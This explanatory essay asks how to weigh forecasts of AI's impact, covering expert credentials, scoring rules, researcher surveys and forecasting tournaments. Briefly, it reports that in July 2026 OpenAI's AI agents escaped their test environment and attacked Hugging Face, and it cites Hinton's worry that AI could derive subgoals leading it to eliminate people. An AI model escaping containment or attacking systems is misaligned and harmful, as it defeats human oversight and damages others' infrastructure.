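# Who counts as an expert on the future impact of AI, and how to weigh predictions by their reasons

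## Forecasts of AI's impact and the question of whom to believe

Forecasts of the impact of artificial intelligence concern what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how they will affect economies and societies. The people who make them come from computer science, business, economics, policy work and competitive forecasting. They disagree widely, sometimes by decades about timing, and sometimes about whether humanity will survive. Few readers can check the technical claims behind these forecasts, so most have to decide whom to believe, and it is not obvious what should make one forecaster more credible than another. It might be training in the right subject, a senior job in the field, or a record of accurate forecasts. Or perhaps none of these matters much, and readers should look instead at the reasons a forecaster gives.

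Credentials alone don't settle whom to believe about AI's impact, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have similar ones and disagree. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who has since also won a Nobel Prize, sees a 10% to 20% risk of AI killing everyone within the next few decades, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs, said in an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

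Both men give reasons. Hinton worries that an AI system pursuing whatever goal people give it may derive subgoals of its own, and that some of these could lead it to want to get rid of people, even if no human intends harm (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually across many separate areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). They also interpret the same events differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton says that a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, and that such agents now exist. LeCun says the agents did exactly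 what their operators had asked, inside badly designed enclosures that failed to contain them.

It is also a little unclear what Hinton is forecasting. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, by 董, recounts that when the BBC asked him in September 2026 about the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, he said 10% was not unreasonable, but that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never before made anything that might be smarter than they are. Ten percent within ten years is much more alarming than 10% over several decades. A month later he told the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison seems a good reason to worry, but his denial that he was making a specific prediction makes the 10% harder to treat as a forecast, meaning a statement about the future definite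 enough to check.

### Four questions under one heading

"What will AI do?" covers at least four questions: capability (which tasks AI systems will be able to perform), timing, adoption (how widely people and firms will use what the systems can do), and consequences, whether for wages and economic growth or for human survival. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society in nearly the same way. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to people answering different questions.

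Forecasts of AI can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In a big survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which requires that employers put the machines to work, it was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, yet a newspaper could easily report both under the same headline. Even when the definition stays the same, changing the wording of the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

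The distinction matters for credibility because the four questions require different knowledge. Someone who builds neural networks is well placed to predict what the next system will be able to do, but whether hospitals will buy it depends on budgets, law and habit, which neural-network research doesn't teach. LeCun's confidence about survival rests partly on the claim that progress will be gradual, while Hinton's concern rests on a claim about what goals very capable systems would develop. A person could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

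People still disagree after sorting out the questions. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Who answers

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of the kinds of experts policymakers might consult. Its 339 experts are highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, key technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists from non-governmental organizations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The questions range from scores on a hard mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems) to the share of working hours in which Americans will use AI. About half of the variation in the answers comes from each expert's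 own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts, so the forecasts policymakers hear depend substantially on which experts they ask.

Several heads of leading AI laboratories have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejects. Leaders of AI companies also disagree with each other about the danger. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gives AI doomsday a "0% chance". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

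Unlike the other groups, superforecasters owe their standing only to their accuracy. The idea goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the Cold War. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" could mean, and he began collecting predictions that he could later check. People become superforecasters in one of two ways, neither of which tests their knowledge of AI. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company behind the site then added them to the pool. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters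 stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

The newest forecasters are AI systems. ForecastBench, a project of the same institute, asks language models questions whose answers are not yet known and compares their accuracy with that of people. By October 2026, the best specialized systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on this benchmark.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of "70% likely" is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so judging accuracy requires a measure. Suppose three people each forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Ann gives every event a 70% chance, Bill gives every event 95%, and Carol gives 90% to the seven that happen and 20% to the three that don't.

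A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Ann is perfectly calibrated. Bill is overconfident, because only 70% of the events he called nearly certain happened.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ann scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each event that happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each one that doesn't, for an average of 0.21 over the ten questions. Bill scores almost 0 on the seven events that happen but 0.90 on each of the three that don't.

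The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise. If Ann gave a 30% chance that an event would not happen, Bill gave 5%, and the event doesn't happen, Ann scores −1.2 and Bill scores −3.0.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) |
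|---|---|---|
| Ann: 70% on everything | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Bill: 95% on everything | 0.27 | −0.93 |
| Carol: 90% on the seven, 20% on the three | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Anyone who says 50% to everything | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Bill does worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. Carol easily beats Ann because she could distinguish the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and Ann could not. Ann is still the better calibrated, since all the events Carol gave a 90% chance happened, which means 90% was too low. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it just by knowing how often things happen in general.

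ForecastBench reports its results on a more intuitive scale, on which a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. According to Harford's explanation, a forecaster would score 70 by giving 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that question is 1, which is bad, but many good answers can dilute it. The logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later answers can offset. Huang's forecast of a 0% chance of extinction risks such a score, though if he is wrong, nobody will be left to calculate it. If humanity survives the next few decades, a 10% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.01 and a 0% forecast earns a perfect 0. That small difference wouldn't show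 whose judgment was better, because scores reveal skill only over many questions and extinction is a single question.

### The layperson and the two experts

Philosophers still debate this problem in the form Alvin Goldman gave it in *Experts* (2001). Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice wants to know which of them to trust. He either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust his own enough to use them, and he has no time to become an expert. Can he still be justified in believing one more than the other? A scientist who judges a colleague has an easier job, because she can compare the colleague's claims with her own views. The novice is more like a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks exist for intellectual expertise.

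Goldman defines an expert, in the strong sense, as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. If two people hold sharply opposed views on the main questions of a field, whichever is largely wrong is not an expert in this sense, regardless of reputation or prizes. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, which includes anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and what others in the field think of it. Hinton and LeCun are surely both experts on machine learning in the weaker sense. It is much less clear whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense on AI's effect on human survival.

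A novice can broadly either assess the issue or assess the people. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes Goldman and his successors as choosing the people, on the grounds that a layperson who tries to settle the issue alone is competing with the experts at what they trained for. This is a difficulty for the proposal that one should ignore who is speaking and look only at the justification. Still, the first of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is the arguments that each side offers. He doubts how much a novice can do with them, because many of the premises belong to the specialty and the novice can't tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. He thinks the way an expert argues can still be an indirect sign of expertise. Anyone can follow Hinton's point about subgoals, but it is harder to judge how likely such subgoals are in a real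 system.

Agreement from other experts is the next kind of evidence, and the obvious method is to count heads. Goldman's objection is that a guru with a thousand obedient followers is still only one opinion. Suppose expert X believes some claim and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false).

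If Y would agree with X's claim 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence for the claim. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. So when Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI, the weight of the signatures depended on how many signers had thought it through for themselves. Signing also shows that someone supports a policy, but not how likely they think disaster is.

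Goldman's third source is appraisal by "meta-experts", people who can rate the experts, in which he includes degrees, professional accreditation and work experience. He treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since the people who award them judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. A field that is mistaken could therefore keep giving credentials to people who hold the same mistaken view. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, so the award gives no reason to believe one over the other.

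A novice can often discover experts' interests and biases more easily than anything else about them. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying. In the AI debate, there is evidence of this kind against every side. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, suggests that those who warn of doom have ulterior motives. LeCun says that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push, and he is building an AI company himself. Under Goldman's rule, a bias counts against an expert when the rival doesn't have a comparable one, so the rule doesn't help a novice choose when both do. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is harder for an outsider to spot.

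The last source of evidence, which Goldman thinks may be the best, is the expert's track record. A novice may lack the knowledge to check an expert's answer when it is given, but Goldman argues that a claim out of a layperson's reach at one time can be within it later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something. Huang and Hinton both appeal to track records. Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," and Hinton replied by pointing to the rogue agents that people used to laugh at. Neither remark meets the standard of a forecasting tournament, which records every prediction beforehand and counts the failures along with the successes.

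Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and most of his examples were easier for a novice to judge than AI is. A novice can see whether a doctor's patients recover or a mechanic's repairs work, but many forecasts about AI cannot be checked for decades. His five kinds of evidence are still the criteria to test on the people and systems that make those forecasts. Credentials are a sensible place to begin because they are the easiest to look up.

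## What education and professional position show

A degree or a job in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how engineers make AI systems, which helps in predicting what the next systems will do. Someone who knows what goes into these systems can ask which inputs have driven their improvement and whether those inputs can keep growing. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued this way in March 2025, when he identified four drivers of progress: training on large amounts of text, further training with rewards for success, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. He expected all four to keep working through 2028. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they have so far.

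Several of Todd's numbers were too low, and one reason was technical. AI had been progressing steadily on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who sees a system gain two points and expects two more next time will predict progress that is much too slow. People can learn this by working with benchmarks, and it can change a forecast by years. But Todd isn't a machine-learning researcher, so his case also suggests that people can learn much of what's relevant without the credential.

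In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue for listening to AI researchers because they know the technology and have watched it progress, which puts them among the people best placed to guess what comes next. But they caution that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect what happens.

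### The subjects a forecast draws on

In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky lists the questions behind his estimate of when "transformative" AI will arrive, along with the fields relevant to each question. By "transformative" he means powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He was then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose staff wrote many of the reports he relied on.

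| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behavior) |
| What would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What should one expect, knowing only how many years, researchers and dollars have gone into AI so far? | Philosophy, probability |
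| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What was past hype about AI like? | History |

AI appears in four of the seven rows, always alongside another subject. Karnofsky concludes that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. He dealt with this by having relevant specialists review most of the reports. For example, machine-learning researchers reviewed the one on training costs and economists the one on explosive growth, though nobody had reviewed the one on past hype. Some reviewers disagreed substantially, but Karnofsky says that none of their objections seemed to reveal a conflict with a clear expert consensus. This seems a sensible use of credentials, since each specialist checks the part they know, but it leaves open who is qualified to put the parts together, which Karnofsky did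 himself.

Karnofsky particularly objects to relying only on AI researchers. He compares asking people who build ever more powerful models when transformative AI will come to asking solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. They know part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity from building. The comparison shows the limits of a builder's knowledge well, since an oil company can know what it can extract and still know little about how the atmosphere will respond. It is less useful as advice, because anyone who distrusts the oil company can ask a climate scientist, and Karnofsky says AI forecasting has no comparable field. He isn't sure that universities are its natural home. He thinks it is closer to predicting who will win an election than to political science, which studies how elections and governments work.

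Even someone who had mastered all of these subjects would need starting assumptions. Tyler Cowen, an economist who is fairly relaxed about AI, states his in *Who are the real AI experts?*, a Marginal Revolution post excerpting his Bloomberg column. He thinks decentralized societies are fairly robust, the world has survived major technological upheavals before, nations will always be rivals, and intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He describes AI's critics as thinking that future AIs could coordinate relatively easily and as putting more weight on how fragile things are. Cowen calls such assumptions priors and asks who is expert at deciding which set is more realistic.

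No profession has an obvious claim to expertise on the future impact of AI. Historians can study part of the question empirically by looking at how well societies coped with the printing press and electricity, Cowen's two examples. It is harder to say whether AI belongs in the same reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The record is reassuring if AI is one more powerful invention, but much less so if it is more like the arrival of a smarter competitor. A machine-learning researcher may know better than a historian which comparison fits the technology, but her training doesn't cover how societies respond to it.

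Cowen suggests national-security specialists as another kind of expert, because they deal with dangerous risks all the time, and he notes that he hasn't seen large numbers of them resign to warn about AI. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because they may never have studied it.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of whether credentials go with accurate forecasts concerns politics. Philip Tetlock, whose doubts about Cold War analysts started the research on superforecasters, recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most had doctorates, and they averaged about twelve years of relevant work experience. From the 1980s until 2003 he asked them about things like elections, economic growth and wars. For a typical question, they gave a probability to each of three possible futures: no change, more of something,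 or less of it. Tetlock collected about 82,000 of these probabilities and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

On average, the experts did no better than if they had given each of the three futures a one-in-three chance. They did worse than simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue. Specialists in a country or topic were about as accurate as experts from other fields forecasting outside their specialty. A doctorate, years of experience, profession, and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy. The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than the rest. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds ("foxes") forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory ("hedgehogs").

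Tetlock also tested undergraduates after giving them short briefings on each topic, and they did much worse than the experts. Knowledge therefore helped up to roughly the level of an educated person who follows the news closely, and further specialization added little. If AI is similar, a forecaster needs to understand the basics of how the systems work, but a professor will not necessarily do better than a well-read amateur. AI may be different, however, because benchmark scores and computing power have followed fairly regular trends, unlike political revolutions, and expertise helps more in a subject with regularities to learn.

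Recent forecasts of AI offer a partial parallel. In spring 2026 LEAP, the panel of AI experts described earlier, predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The groups differed more on when AI would be able to complete tasks of eight hours or more, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On both questions the superforecasters, who were not selected for their knowledge of AI, were closer to the experts than to the public. They must have either learned enough about the subject to think much as the experts do or read what the experts think.

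### Ninety-five dated predictions

For a while, there seemed to be direct evidence that AI experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that Singularity Institute researchers had collected from writings dating back to the 1950s. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a person's. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median date and compared them. They reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. They also found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an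 "AI expert" when it came to predicting dates.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public version of the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this label seems to cover both experts who used their intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which are exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

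The mistake put some of the same people on both sides. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist, each counted as an expert in one place and a non-expert in another, depending on whether they had given reasons that time. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, was among the experts. Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly, but Armstrong regrouped the predictions by what their authors did:

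| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years away | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

These groups gave different dates. AGI researchers, who work directly on human-level AI, gave early dates, as the futurists did, while half of the people outside all three groups put AI more than 75 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", and a few dozen predictions divided among four groups can't support a strong conclusion. They also don't show whether any group was more accurate.

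Some of the original paper's findings still hold. The experts did contradict each other, and every group except the last still favored dates 10 to 25 years away. That is suspicious because the predictions were made over several decades, and a correct date should get closer as time passes. Armstrong and Sotala also argued, from research on bias, that experts shouldn't be expected to predict AI's arrival well, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect that argument. A researcher who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out how accurate she was, so she gets little chance to improve.

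The misread column does show that predictions based on authority had much the same dates as the rest. Grace finds this unsurprising, since whether someone mentions their reasons on a given occasion seems fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he brings up hardware trends.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and who are experts by any ordinary standard. In 2022, 738 people took part, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

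The dates mentioned earlier, 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, come from the 2023 survey. Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the later date shouldn't include the time employers would need to adopt the machines. In both, the machines had to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Yet Grace and colleagues found a gap between the two dates of 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. They assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't plausibly explain the gap.

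They don't know what explains the seven-decade gap. Before answering, the people who got the question about occupations had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the people who got the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for such a large gap.

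Asking for the forecast in a different form also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. Others gave the probability of this happening by fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Both versions ask for the same belief, so the two groups' answers would have been closer if AI researchers had a settled view of when such machines will arrive.

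Laypeople can be even more sensitive to wording, at least about small probabilities. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues suggest that technical training may protect AI researchers from swings of that size, but the difference between one researcher's 5% and another's 10% still deserves little weight.

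One response is to stop reporting a single date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with very high confidence, showing the whole range of answers and, with only moderate confidence, combining the questions about tasks and occupations. Combining them stops journalists from picking whichever date makes the better headline, but it doesn't make the researchers' beliefs consistent, and an average of 2047 and 2116 isn't obviously better than either date.

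In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. Both groups had published at the same top venues, so their credentials as AI researchers were about equal. The difference may come from culture, the news they read, or something else that has little to do with technical knowledge.

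The latest survey, from December 2024, covers over 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers were this far off even though they had published in the field whose progress they were forecasting. But the question also depends on mathematics, and publishing a paper on neural networks doesn't teach anyone how close a famous conjecture is to a proof.

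LEAP's experts came closer a year later, on an easier version of the question. Murphy and colleagues reported that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But Sarma and colleagues reported that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less. A policymaker who consulted just one of them might have heard that it would very probably happen or that it very probably wouldn't.

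### A wording error in the LEAP report

Even when experts answer a question carefully, the people who run the survey can misreport what they meant. LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

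The institute had actually asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A presidential candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

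Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous in 2030, whatever happens. She might answer 23%, because that is the average share of votes she expects the rapid scenario to get. But if she gives the single most likely result, she should answer 0%. A second expert is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of the panelists will be too easily impressed and choose "rapid" anyway. He also answers 23%, though he gives rapid progress almost no chance. Readers can't distinguish between these two experts from the published average.

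Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design at first. He argued that no instrument measures whether progress was "rapid", and that using the panel's later vote as the answer lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. He agreed that the report needed to explain this better. By December 2, 2025, after further argument from a critic who writes as titotal, the institute had changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one question, and most of LEAP's questions are conventional ones that can be clearly settled.

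Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress, such as AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The correction doesn't address this. Respondents couldn't choose stagnation, and the options they had may make fast progress seem normal. Murphy replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Since experts disagree about what AI can do now, we should expect them to disagree about 2030 too.

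### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

People's expectations about AI can influence which field they choose. In Armstrong's regrouped data, the AGI researchers gave the earliest dates. They may have known the most, but someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is also unlikely to spend a career trying to build it. Views on danger have the same problem. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. These explanations have opposite implications for whom to trust, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between them.

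An older survey shows how much the choice of experts can matter. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups' median dates for a 50% chance all fell between 2040 and 2050. But the average probability they gave to an "existential catastrophe" as the long-run result was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and its risks, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association.

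The groups most worried about catastrophe also replied most often. Of the people from the AGI conferences, 65% answered, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended, so those people knew who was asking. They supplied 115 of the 170 responses, so the overall average of 18% mostly reflects their views, though a reader might take it for the opinion of "AI experts".

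AI Impacts avoids the worst of this by sending its surveys to every author it can find at the chosen venues, but about 85% of them don't reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that the many AI researchers who aren't concerned about risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replies to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit over a question about extinction. Most importantly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

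That last result is evidence against the idea that worried activists produced the 5%. We can learn little from it about researchers who stay away because they find the subject silly. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of those who didn't answer, though she doubts that figure. Senior researchers are also underrepresented. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, although seniority made little difference to how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes were.

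A more basic objection to treating these respondents as experts on the future is that only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and only 10.3% about its social effects. This supports Karnofsky's impression that AI researchers don't seem to be thinking very hard about the topic. It also makes it hard to choose whose answers to rely on, because the researchers who are least likely to have entered the field because of the topic are also the ones who have thought least about it.

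### What people gain from their predictions

Money can affect forecasts on every side. Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned about AI risk, helped fund the AI Impacts surveys while Karnofsky was among its leaders, and critics have asked whether this influenced the results. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias in who replies. Someone who wanted that bias would be unlikely to spend $100,000 on reducing it.

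Company leaders have far more money at stake. A prediction that AI will soon do most of the world's work is also a reason to invest in the company that makes it, and even a warning that AI might destroy humanity suggests that the product is powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centers and military AI while tech executives get very rich. Their financial interest is a good reason to be wary of the executives, but it isn't evidence about how capable AI will be, since people can profit from true predictions too.

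Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, acknowledges the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on how much good AI could do. He explains that he had said little about the benefits before, partly because AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists. He adds that spending too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for promoting what one owns, is bad for the soul. He still has an incentive to promote AI, though being aware of it may help him resist it.

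Self-interest doesn't predict everything that people in the industry say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Slower AI development could cost them a lot of money. A cynic could still explain the statement by self-interest, because tools for pacing every company at once wouldn't put any of them behind its rivals, and the warning that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research makes them sound impressive. But if self-interest can explain both boasts and warnings, it can't be used to tell which predictions are false.

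Readers who know what a speaker stands to gain can tell which way a prediction may be biased, but not how large the error is or whether there is one. Company leaders have more to gain from bold predictions than academic researchers or superforecasters. Yet in Todd's comparison of forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026, the leaders were only a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

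## How AI forecasters have scored so far

Comparing forecasters fairly requires that they answer the same questions, in numbers, before anyone knows the outcomes. Heads of AI companies mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, which are hard to score. But experts and superforecasters have answered the same questions in two large projects, and some of the answers can now be checked.

### The 2022 tournament

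LEAP's organizers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The tournament's report lists 32 experts in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 who study long-run risks in general, which adds up to 80. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, swaps the two totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

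The organizers chose the experts from hundreds of volunteers based on their publications and work history. Some were well-published AI researchers and others were graduate students. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts may have expected faster AI progress than a random sample of specialists would have.

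Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after more debate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's forecasts.

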